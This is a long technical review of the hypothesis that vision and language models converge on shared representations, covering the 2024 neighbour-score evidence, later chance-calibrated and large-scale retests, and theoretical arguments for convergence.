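The team report in an appendix that, before adopting the mutual nearest-neighbour score, they tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. To connect the two measures, they built a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours. With this version, the trend across modalities was unclear when the neighbourhoods were large and became more pronounced as they shrank.

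The team switched to a measure of close neighbours after the first measure showed little, so the 2024 results are better evidence for a trend among close neighbours than for convergence of the whole similarity structure. It is still reasonable to care more about whether robins are near sparrows than about how far they are from submarines. The choice of measure matters less for the 78 vision models, where most of the measures the team tried gave highly correlated scores.

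A score of 0.16 means that, on average, 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. Koepke and colleagues put the chance level at about 0.01, so the models share roughly sixteen times as many neighbours as unrelated representations would.

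The maximum score of 1 is not a realistic target either. On the same kind of Wikipedia data, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found scores of about 0.5 between two vision models or two language models, but 0.143 between a vision model and a language model. A score of 0.16 is therefore about a third of the agreement found within a modality. On two collections with more informative captions, scores across modalities passed 0.3, higher than the score between CLIP's own image and text representations, even though CLIP is trained to bring the two together. Pictures and words can therefore be closely linked in practice even when the neighbour score is modest, but on these figures vision and language models were still far from sharing one representation.

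### Limits that the authors concede

Some information exists in only one modality. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument strictly holds only if every kind of record preserves all the information about the underlying events. They suggest a more cautious version of the hypothesis, in which models converge fully if they are large enough and their inputs are rich enough. Otherwise, the information shared by the inputs and the capacity of each model limit how far the models converge. Huh and colleagues do not know whether this limit matters in practice.

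Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the hypothesis's four authors and co-wrote Koepke and colleagues' critique, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia photographs and captions contain very similar information by design. He said most data are hard to translate between images and text in this way, and pointed out that people still visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

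Huh and colleagues also restrict the hypothesis to systems that must perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts largely unrelated to a general representation of the world. In 2024, they also did not see the same level of convergence in every field. Robotics had no standard way to represent the state of the world, which they attribute partly to slow, expensive hardware that limits the amount and variety of training data.

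"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also acknowledges that researchers' preferences could make models resemble one another, and resemble people, even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. AI researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform as people do, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. If strong models match human brains or judgements, that would not by itself show that both had discovered the structure of the world, because people chose the tasks, the data and which models to keep developing.

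These restrictions make the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to refute. If two models fail to converge, a defender can say that the captions were too thin, the models too small or the task too narrow. Isola told Quanta Magazine that he finds convergence more compelling than its absence because science looks for universals, while Efros thinks the differences reveal more. A fair test would have to specify in advance how much similarity the shared information allows, which the 2024 experiments did not do. Gröger et al. and Koepke et al. have since retested the trend with chance-corrected scores, larger collections and newer models.

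### What would follow if it were true

Huh and colleagues draw several practical conclusions from the hypothesis. These are inferences, and the experiments above did not test them.

The hypothesis predicts that different kinds of training data should be partly interchangeable. If images and text both lead to the same representation, the best vision model should learn from sentences as well as images, and the best language model from images as well as text. It should also be possible to estimate how many pixels help a model as much as one word. *Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025), which Isola co-wrote, tested this prediction by passing images, and text that did not describe them, through one shared network. Adding the text consistently improved performance on visual tasks, and the paper estimated how many words helped as much as one image. This result confirms the prediction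 but is weak evidence for the hypothesis as a whole, because text can contain useful information about what pictures show even if separately trained networks never converge.

Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to hallucinate less, meaning that they produce fewer false statements, provided that future training data are diverse and complete enough. Results from 2026 partly bear this out:

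- *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that errors in broad knowledge of a subject fell from 54.75 per cent in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91 per cent in larger commercial ones. Errors of detail fell much less.
- In tests on programming requests, *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found that hallucination on theoretically impossible tasks fell from 84 per cent in the smallest models to 32 per cent in the largest. Size hardly helped with plausible names of software packages that do not exist.
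- Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint, found that larger models start their answers more accurately but that their error rate grows faster, in relative terms, as the answer goes on. Even so, on one benchmark the share of supported claims rose from 37.1 per cent in the smallest model of a family to 75.2 per cent in the largest.

We would expect roughly this pattern if larger models memorized more, whether or not their representations converge. The package names also show a limit of the inference, because a model of how things in the world go together can rule out an impossible program but is little help in determining whether anyone ever published a package under an ordinary name.

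Huh and colleagues predict that larger models will amplify the social biases in their training data less, though they acknowledge earlier evidence that large models can make these biases worse. They expect a model's biases to match those in the data more accurately, rather than disappear. Where the data misrepresent the world, this is hard to reconcile with convergence on reality.

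## Does the trend survive stricter measurement?

All these predictions assume that representations become more alike as models improve. For vision and language models, the main evidence is a neighbour score that rose to 0.16 on 1,024 photographs and captions. Three papers from 2026 repeated the comparison under stricter conditions. Each found that only part of the trend held up, but they disagree about how to describe that part.

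### Chance agreement in wide and deep networks

Gröger and colleagues start from a statistical problem. Two networks with nothing in common do not score zero on CKA, because the score adds up squared covariances between their units. In any finite set of items, two unrelated units correlate slightly by accident. Squaring makes every accident positive, and wider layers have more of them. For random, unrelated representations whose units have a variance of 1, the expected total is

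$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where $C$ is the table of covariances between the two networks' units, $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the numbers of units, and $n$ is the number of items. After division by CKA's denominator, the chance level is of order $d/n$. For pure noise with the same width $d$ in both networks, it works out at roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items and 1,024 units that is 0.5, and with 8,192 units it is about 0.89. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. Larger models are usually wider, so their CKA scores can rise with size even if the models have nothing in common.

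The neighbour score has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on network width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance is just under 0.01.

Depth causes a separate problem that also affects the neighbour score, because Huh and colleagues kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 such pairs, while a 24-layer model and an 80-layer model have 1,920. The highest score expected by chance rises with the number of pairs, though slowly, no faster than the square root of its logarithm. But when Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of simulated models with random numbers, the highest CKA score was clearly greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

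### Setting the zero point by shuffling

Their remedy is to find out what score the same two models reach when their inputs do not correspond:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, as in the original experiment.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random partner, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
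4. Repeat the shuffling, for example 200 times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
5. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1.

The last step uses the formula

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20. The calibrated score is then (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.125. An observed score of 0.18 would become 0 because it is below the threshold.

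Shuffling doesn't change the width of a representation, so the threshold already includes the inflation from width. Repeating the search over layers on the shuffled data means the threshold also includes the inflation from depth. In the simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave scores that rose with depth. With the full procedure, calibrated scores for pure noise stayed at zero, and the false alarm rate was at most about 5 per cent.

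The threshold is set near the top of the range of scores that chance produces, not at their average, so a weak but real resemblance can be scored as zero. The procedure also corrects only for chance, so it does not remove agreement that comes from the shared habits of photographers and caption writers.

### What calibration removed

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs from the 2024 experiment. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity score, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

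They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They present it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, because identical layouts always have identical neighbourhoods, but different layouts can also share the same neighbourhoods.

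The CKA trend is weaker, with a correlation of 0.45, but it has not disappeared. The weakening also matters less than it might seem, because Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA and did not base their case on it. More importantly, the trend in the neighbour score remained, so the width and depth of the models do not explain the main finding of 2024.

The team found a similar split when they compared four sizes of VideoMAE, a network trained on video clips, with the same language models. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. The neighbour score rose with language capability, but only for the two largest video models, which suggests that one weak model can limit agreement however good the other is.

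### From a thousand items to fifteen million

All of these results come from about a thousand items at a time. In such a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very near. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, first a million pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

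As the collection grew, the nearest neighbours got closer, but the two models increasingly chose different ones. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its nearest neighbour (1 means that two vectors point the same way) rose from 0.80 to 0.91 with a million items. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. But the neighbour score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million for $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for $k=1$. Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the models can make sensible choices that don't match, because the vision model finds another car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car.

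As the collection grew, scores between models of the same modality at most halved, while the score between vision and language fell about fiftyfold, so the fall is not just a general effect of larger collections. With $k=1$, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These are generous comparisons, since each pair shares a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't share one, scored lower, but their score was still far more stable than the score across modalities. Koepke and colleagues found the same drop with stronger models, other model families and a fresh choice of layers at each size.

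The result changes if $k$ grows with the collection. When the team set $k$ to 1 per cent of the items (10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million), agreement stayed level across all sizes. Gröger and colleagues' ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the local agreement behind their Aristotelian hypothesis may be agreement about fairly broad categories.

### Divergence or a harder question?

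The models stay the same as the collection grows, so the score must fall because the test becomes harder, not because the models diverge. Suppose two models sort items into the same 100 equal groups but order the items within each group in unrelated ways. Among 1,024 items, each group has about ten members, so an item's ten nearest neighbours are almost the same in both models and the score is close to 1. Among a million items, each group has 10,000 members, so the ten nearest neighbours rarely overlap and the score is about 0.001. If $k$ is instead set to 1 per cent of the collection, the score is close to 1 in both cases. Agreement on broad groups alone would therefore produce the pattern that Koepke and colleagues found.

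One possible reply is that the chance level also falls as the collection grows. With 1,024 items, a score of 0.135 is about 14 times chance. With 15 million items, chance is 10 in 15 million, so a score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. In the example with 100 groups, the score never exceeds 100 times chance, however large the collection. By this reasoning, the real models must agree on distinctions much finer than broad categories.

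Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of about 1 per cent is not convergence, however far above chance it is. They also report that the matches in the largest collections are mostly near-duplicates that their filter missed, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently. These near-duplicates weaken the argument that the overlap is above chance, because the scores rest on so few matches. With 1,024 queries, a score of 0.008 with ten neighbours each is about 80 shared neighbours, and a score of 0.001 with $k=1$ is a single matching query.

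Convergence means that agreement rises with capability, so the more direct test is whether better language models score higher in the large collection. With $k=10$ and a million items, the differences between language models shrank and the trend disappeared, but it returned when $k$ was set to 1 per cent of the collection. The disappearance is hard to interpret because every score was close to zero, which left little room for a trend to show. Short Wikipedia captions may also lack the details needed to choose among thousands of similar photographs. To test this, the team had Google's Gemini model write new descriptions, averaging 478 words, for nearly all of the million photographs. Scores were higher but still fell as the collection grew. So there is evidence that coarse agreement rises with capability, but no evidence that fine agreement does or that models are growing apart.

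### Do newer language models continue the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend predicted later models. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark performance to the neighbour score with DINOv2, using 19 language models from the original study. They then tested the line on 36 other models, most of them newer, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and an open model from OpenAI. $R^2$ can be negative in this test, and a negative value means that the line predicts the 36 models' scores less well than guessing their average would.

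| Benchmark | What it tests | $R^2$, original 19 models | $R^2$, 36 added models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues if capability is measured by text prediction or everyday common sense, but not if it is measured by knowledge or reasoning. A negative $R^2$ shows only that the old line fits badly, so similarity could still be rising with capability, but more slowly. However, models that beat the strongest of the original 19 on the reasoning benchmarks were no more similar to DINOv2.

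Models departed from the line even without post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Post-training could still contribute by moving a model's representations away from those of vision models. When the team tested the models without post-training separately, $R^2$ was slightly negative even for Wikitext and HellaSwag, so the partial continuation in the table depends on which models are included.

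This test used the same four sizes of DINOv2 throughout as its vision models. If a weak video model can limit agreement, an older image model might do so too. Nobody has yet scaled vision and language models together using recent models. The language models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the test did not include the strongest systems of 2026.

The trend is weaker still in other modalities. With 1,000 items, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between language models and a video model rose only slightly as the language models became more capable, and agreement with an audio model did not rise at all. Audio captions tend to be very short, which may explain the flat result. As with images, scores for both comparisons fell in collections of 100,000 items when $k$ was fixed but stayed stable when $k$ grew.

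### Several captions for one picture

The original experiment paired each photograph with exactly one caption, but real data don't always match one to one. Before removing duplicates, Koepke and colleagues found that 24.6 per cent of the images in their Wikipedia data had more than one caption and 7.1 per cent of the captions belonged to more than one image.

Koepke and colleagues tested the neighbour score on a dataset with up to 12 generated images for each text and up to 11 generated captions for each photograph. With $k=10$, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. When images are added, an image's nearest neighbours become other images made from the same text. The language model has only one copy of that text, so the text's nearest neighbours are different texts. RSA and CKA hardly changed on the same data. Koepke and colleagues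 accept that this drop is a flaw in the neighbour score, and it should not count as evidence against convergence.

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent*, report an apparently opposite result. They averaged a language model's vectors for several captions of one photograph, and a vision model's vectors for several images generated from one caption. Both kinds of averaging increased agreement between vision and language models. A longer paper, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), found that the gains levelled off at about ten captions or seven images.

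The two sets of results are compatible. Koepke and colleagues added the extra captions as separate items, whereas He and colleagues averaged them into one, which kept the pairing one-to-one. He and colleagues also measured agreement by regression, so their scores are not comparable with neighbour scores. They suggest that averaging extracts a "universal semantic core". A more modest explanation is that an average contains less of any one writer's phrasing, so it is easier to predict. In line with this, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* found that averaging captions helped when predicting language from vision, and averaging images helped when predicting vision from language.

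Another result from He and colleagues suggests that agreement goes beyond broad categories. They used pairs of images generated from the same text, with one image in each pair chosen by a person as the better one. The preferred images matched the language models' representations more closely, in both directions of prediction. Since both images in a pair came from the same text, category alone cannot explain the difference. But neither this result nor the averaging shows whether agreement rises with capability.

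### Where longer captions stop helping

Short captions do not appear to be the only reason that vision models agree less with language models than with each other. Koepke and colleagues tested longer captions on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labelled by object, using Gemini descriptions that ranged from one sentence to more than 1,000 words. Agreement between vision and language models rose at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, below the agreement between two vision models.

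The size of the remaining gap depended on the measure. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent by RSA. To find out why, the team rebuilt both representations from their strongest directions of variation. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.75 with only the top three directions to 0.55 with all of them. Using all the directions instead of three lowered the score between two vision models by only 0.02, and between two language models by even less. The weaker directions therefore contain structure that models of the same modality share, but vision and language models organise them differently. Koepke and colleagues compare this to the perceptual worlds of different animal species, which overlap only in part.

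They conclude that the modalities share coarse structure but arrange fine structure differently. But within single ImageNet classes, where every difference is fine, their RSA between vision and language reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level for vision models, a smaller gap than for the collection as a whole. "Coarse" and "fine" may therefore be too simple a description of what the modalities share.

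RSA on the original 1,024 photographs also rose with better captions, from 0.48 with the shortest Gemini descriptions to 0.64 with longer ones. Gröger and colleagues used the original Wikipedia captions, which are noisier than any of these, so their calibrated scores probably understate how similar the representations of vision and language models can be.

### Relations without distances

You et al. question the Aristotelian hypothesis on different grounds. CKA covers the whole layout and uses the size of distances, while the neighbour score does neither, so either difference could explain why only one of the two measures keeps its trend. To separate these explanations, they used their measure based on the shortest tree of links that joins all the items, which covers the whole layout but ignores the size of distances.

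A repeat of the comparison used the same 204 pairs of models, with 500 shuffles for each. Both the neighbour score and the tree score were above chance for every pair, and both generally rose with model size. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation with size was 0.91 for the neighbour score and 0.77 for the tree score. These results suggest that agreement about which items are related grows with model size, both locally and across the whole layout.

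The tree is a less independent test than it appears. Unless distances are tied, the shortest tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree measure is therefore likely to follow the neighbour score, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

Koepke and colleagues also found a trend in calibrated RSA, which compares the rank order of all the distances. Across the 19 original language models, performance on HellaSwag explained 60 per cent of the variation in calibrated RSA, and performance on Wikitext explained 69 per cent. For calibrated CKA, the figures were 21 and 32 per cent. So at least one measure of the whole layout kept a clear trend after calibration, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only local agreement grows. The trend did not extend to the added models, for which both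 measures had a negative $R^2$ on all six benchmarks.

You and colleagues then asked whether the models also agree about how far apart related items are. For this they weighted each shared neighbour or link by

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log D_X(i,j)-\log D_Y(i,j)\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X(i,j)$ and $D_Y(i,j)$ are the distances between items $i$ and $j$ in the two models, rescaled to a common range. Here $\tau$ sets the strictness of the test and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. If two distances differ by 10 per cent, the shared neighbour receives 91 per cent of full credit at $\tau=1$, 39 per cent at $\tau=0.1$ and almost none at $\tau=0.01$.

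| Strictness | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Correlation of neighbour score with language model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.91 |
| $\tau=1$ | 86% | 83% | 0.74 |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 39% | 35% | 0.38 |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 6% | 5% | 0.27 |

Scores have to fall as the test becomes stricter, so the first two columns show little about convergence. The last column is more informative because a rank correlation would stay the same if every score shrank in proportion. Most of the decline happens by $\tau=0.1$, well before the test requires near-perfect agreement. As language models get larger, they match vision models more closely on which items are neighbours, but much less consistently on how far apart those neighbours are.

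The distances are still roughly similar, though. Keeping 86 per cent of the score at $\tau=1$ is about what one would expect if the distances between shared neighbours typically differed by 15 to 20 per cent. You and colleagues found the same pattern with cosine similarity, with a distance measure that adapts to the local shape of the data, and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

Like Gröger and colleagues, they used about 1,000 items and mostly older language models. Neither study therefore shows whether growing agreement about neighbours or links would hold among a million items, or for the newer models that did not follow the trend on reasoning benchmarks.

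### What has been shown to converge

Putting the three retests together, the evidence for convergence between vision and language models depends on what they are supposed to share:

| What the models might share | Agreement | Does it rise with capability or size? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours within the closest 1 per cent | Well above chance | Yes in older models, but in newer ones it depends on the benchmark |
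| Ten nearest neighbours among a million items or more | Close to zero | No rise found |
| Links in the shortest tree | Well above chance | Yes in older models, not tested in newer ones |
| Rank order of all distances | Moderate | Yes in older models, but newer ones do not continue the trend |
| Strongest directions of variation | High with detailed captions | Weakly in older models, and newer ones do not continue the trend |
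| Exact distances | Low | Less and less as the test becomes stricter |

The best-supported claim is that vision and language models agree about roughly which things belong together, and that this agreement grew with capability among language models released up to about early 2024. Chance, model width and model depth do not explain it. These results do not support the much stronger claim that models are converging on one shared representation. That would require agreement about fine distinctions and distances to rise as well, and the trend to continue in newer models.

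The high agreement on the strongest directions suggests that vision and language models may already share most of their coarse structure. A flat trend could then mean that little coarse convergence remains, but it could also mean that old vision models or poor captions are limiting the agreement. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to scale both kinds of model together and test them on a large collection of images with detailed descriptions.

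## Why might separately trained networks learn the same representation?

Whether the trend continues in newer models depends partly on what causes it. Huh and colleagues propose three causes, which correspond to the parts of the standard recipe for training a network:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f,x)\big]+\mathcal{R}(f)$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the network could compute with some setting of its parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is a function's error on an input $x$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty that favours simpler functions. Training searches $\mathcal{F}$ for the function with the lowest total of error and penalty. More tasks and data add requirements that a function must meet to keep its error low, a larger network has a larger $\mathcal{F}$, and a bias towards simplicity acts through $\mathcal{R}$.

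### Many tasks, large networks and simple solutions

Each task a network is trained on rules out some representations. A network that only has to separate birds from fish can ignore the colour of a robin's breast, but one that also has to name species cannot. Huh and colleagues infer that fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows, so general-purpose models have fewer ways to differ. They count next-word prediction as training on many tasks at once.

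Tasks constrain the information in a representation much more than the distances within it, which weakens this argument. An invertible linear map can change the distances, as in the earlier example of the sparrow and the trout. If the next layer undoes the map, the network's outputs stay the same on every task, however many tasks are added.

The capacity argument assumes there is one best representation. Two small networks may be unable to compute it and may learn different approximations, while two large networks can both learn it. But if many representations are equally good, larger networks can compute more of them and so have more ways to differ from each other. The argument also requires different training objectives to have similar optima, which is far from obvious for a vision model and a language model.

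Huh and colleagues offer simplicity as a partial explanation. Networks tend to find simple fits to their data even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and they propose that this tendency strengthens with size. Large networks would then arrive at the same simple solution out of the many available. However, a network can compute a simple input-output function with complicated internals.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, examined networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so it draws a single picture, and each neuron's activity can also be viewed as a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained another network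 to draw the same skull. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps using random batches of data.

The two networks produced the same picture, but their internal representations were very different. The network trained with SGD split information about one concept into disconnected pieces, and features that should vary independently affected one another. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". The Picbreeder network had much less of it, and changing its weights was a much better way to vary meaningful parts of the picture.

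Two networks can agree on every possible input and still have very different internals, which counts against inferring a shared representation from good performance. It is weaker evidence against convergence among ordinary networks, because networks trained with SGD could all be fractured in similar ways. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that the problem extends from drawings to large models, and they allow that other uses of SGD might avoid it.

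### From co-occurrence to similarity

The three pressures are reasons for networks to agree, but they leave open what the networks would agree on. Huh and colleagues offer one candidate, which they derive for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Their learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns to distinguish pairs that belong together from random pairs. Positive pairs are events that occur close together in time, and negative pairs are two events drawn independently. The network scores each pair by the inner product of its two representations. The derivation has four steps:

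1. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a positive pair consists of events $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their overall probabilities. A negative pair consists of $a$ and $b$ with probability $P(a)P(b)$.
2. If positive and negative pairs are equally common, the odds that a pair $(a,b)$ is positive are $P(a,b)$ to $P(a)P(b)$.
3. The training loss is lowest when the network's score for each pair equals the logarithm of these odds.
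4. The network therefore approaches

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two events, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If positive and negative pairs are not equally common, the only change to the result is an added constant.

Suppose a robin appears with probability 0.2, someone digs the garden with probability 0.2, and the two occur together with probability 0.08. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The actual probability is twice that, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 2, or about 0.69. If the joint probability were 0.04, the PMI would be 0, and at 0.02 it would be −0.69. A network trained this way places events close together when they tend to occur together.

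Suppose that every event produces exactly one photograph and one caption, and that no two events share either. The photographs of the robin and the digging then occur together as often as the events do, and so do the captions. All the probabilities in the formula are the same for photographs, captions and events, so separately trained vision and language networks approach the same table of similarities.

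The proof needs the one-to-one assumption for this last step. Suppose a sparrow also appears with probability 0.2, but the probability that it appears together with digging is only 0.02. In the photographs, digging has a PMI of 0.69 with the robin and −0.69 with the sparrow. If the captions call both "a bird", that caption has a probability of 0.4, and the probability that it occurs together with digging is 0.10. Its PMI with digging is therefore log(0.10/0.08), or 0.22. The language network cannot recover the two original values from these captions, however large it is. This is one reason to expect richer captions to increase agreement, as they did in the experiments above.

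The assumption also fails if one event can produce many photographs, though this does less harm. If the lighting varies at random from one photograph to the next, the probability of each version cancels out of the ratio and the PMI stays the same. But if the lighting persists, photographs taken in the same light occur together more often than we would expect from their events alone. The vision network then learns similarities that are absent from the captions.

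Even in the idealised world, some sets of numbers cannot form a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact match is possible if the world is smooth enough, but their proof requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance. The robin and the digging violate this condition because they do occur together more often than chance. Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed. More importantly, the language models in their main experiment predict the next token instead of contrasting pairs, so the derivation does not cover them directly.

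### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues illustrate the derivation with colour. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from small photographs and calculated the PMI of the colours. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and measured the distances between the sentences' representations in two language models, one contrastive and one trained to fill in missing words. They found the three-dimensional layout that best fitted each set of distances, and rotated and rescaled the layouts to match CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match perceived differences. All three layouts roughly reproduced the CIELAB layout, with similar colours close together.

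The result for pixels is not very surprising, because neighbouring pixels usually lie on the same surface and so have similar colours whatever the photograph shows. The result for words is more interesting, because the spelling of "orange" does not indicate that it lies between red and yellow. The word result also suggests that the effect is not limited to contrastive learners. But the test was small, with 20 words in three dimensions, and colour is an unusually favourable subject because photographs record it directly and people have common names for it.

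### When equal predictions require equal representations

Another line of theory starts from what networks output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study networks that assign probabilities to possible outputs $y$, such as labels or next words, by

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's last representation of the input, and $g(y)$ is a vector for each output. This family includes many image classifiers as well as the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Suppose two networks in this family assign exactly the same probabilities for every input. The proof that their representations must then match is short:

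1. Take the ratio of the probabilities of two outputs, such as "robin" and "sparrow". The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is $(g(\text{robin})-g(\text{sparrow}))^\top f(x)$.
2. The probabilities are equal, so this number is the same in both networks.
3. If each representation has $M$ numbers, repeat this for $M$ pairs of outputs. As long as the difference vectors are linearly independent in each network, the resulting equations have one solution, $f'(x)=A f(x)$, where $A$ is the same invertible matrix for every input.

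The third step requires at least $M+1$ possible outputs. Language models easily meet this requirement because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Kornblith and colleagues' classifiers don't meet it, because they have 64 units before the output but only ten labels.

The theorem still allows large differences between representations, because $A$ can be any invertible matrix. It could move the sparrow next to the trout, in which case CCA would be perfect but the neighbour score could be low. The theorem also covers only the last representation and two networks with the same set of outputs, which excludes comparisons between ordinary vision and language models. In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that real networks converged with more data, more capacity and longer training, but they measured this by linear match, which is a lenient measure. The theorem also relates networks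 only to each other, not to the world. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) relates learned representations to the hidden variables behind the data, but only under an assumed account of how those variables produce the data.

Exactly equal probabilities never occur in practice, and nearly equal ones are not enough. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two networks can have almost the same output probabilities and representations that no linear map can match. Suppose that, for a photograph of a robin, two networks give the following probabilities:

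| | Robin | Sparrow | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Network B | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is only about 0.002 here. But Roeder and colleagues' proof uses logarithms of ratios of probabilities, and for sparrow to trout that logarithm is 2.2 in A and −2.2 in B. Network A could therefore place the photograph nearer to sparrows and network B nearer to trout, with almost no loss of accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues build their counterexample in a similar way. They rearrange the clusters that belong to different labels, then make both networks more and more confident, which shrinks the difference between their outputs towards zero but leaves their representations just as different.

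Trained networks can perform similarly well but have substantially different representations, as Nielsen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. The problem may be less severe in language models, since many words can plausibly come next and a good model cannot put nearly all the probability on one.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions, based on log probabilities, and prove that a small value does guarantee similar representations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks had closer output distributions by this measure and more similar representations, which supports the capacity argument in a simple setting. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to representations that match only within a margin of error, and reports such matches in existing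 pretrained models.

### Noise that selects one solution

Even with identical outputs, something in training would have to choose among all the possible linear maps. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that the noise in SGD can do this in a simplified network. The proof first appeared in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025). The network is a chain of matrices:

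$$f(x)=M^O W_D\cdots W_1 M^I x$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ to $W_D$, while $M^I$ and $M^O$ stay fixed and stand in for the rest of a larger network. This chain has infinitely many perfect solutions. One layer can stretch the direction that separates robins from trout a hundredfold if the next layer shrinks it by the same factor. The output stays the same, but the representation between the two layers changes, so almost all pairs of perfect solutions have different similarity structures.

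SGD favours some of these solutions over others. Each step uses a few random examples, and the resulting noise acts approximately like an extra penalty on the size of each example's gradient (the weight adjustment computed from that example). The gradient for a layer depends on the size of the representation entering it and the size of the error signal coming back from later layers. Stretching the representation along one direction increases the first and reduces the second, and a single balance between them minimises the penalty. Up to rotation and scale, that balance is the same for every network the theorem covers, whatever its width, depth or fixed parts. It is also the same if one network's inputs are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, which is how Ziyin and Chuang model two modalities.

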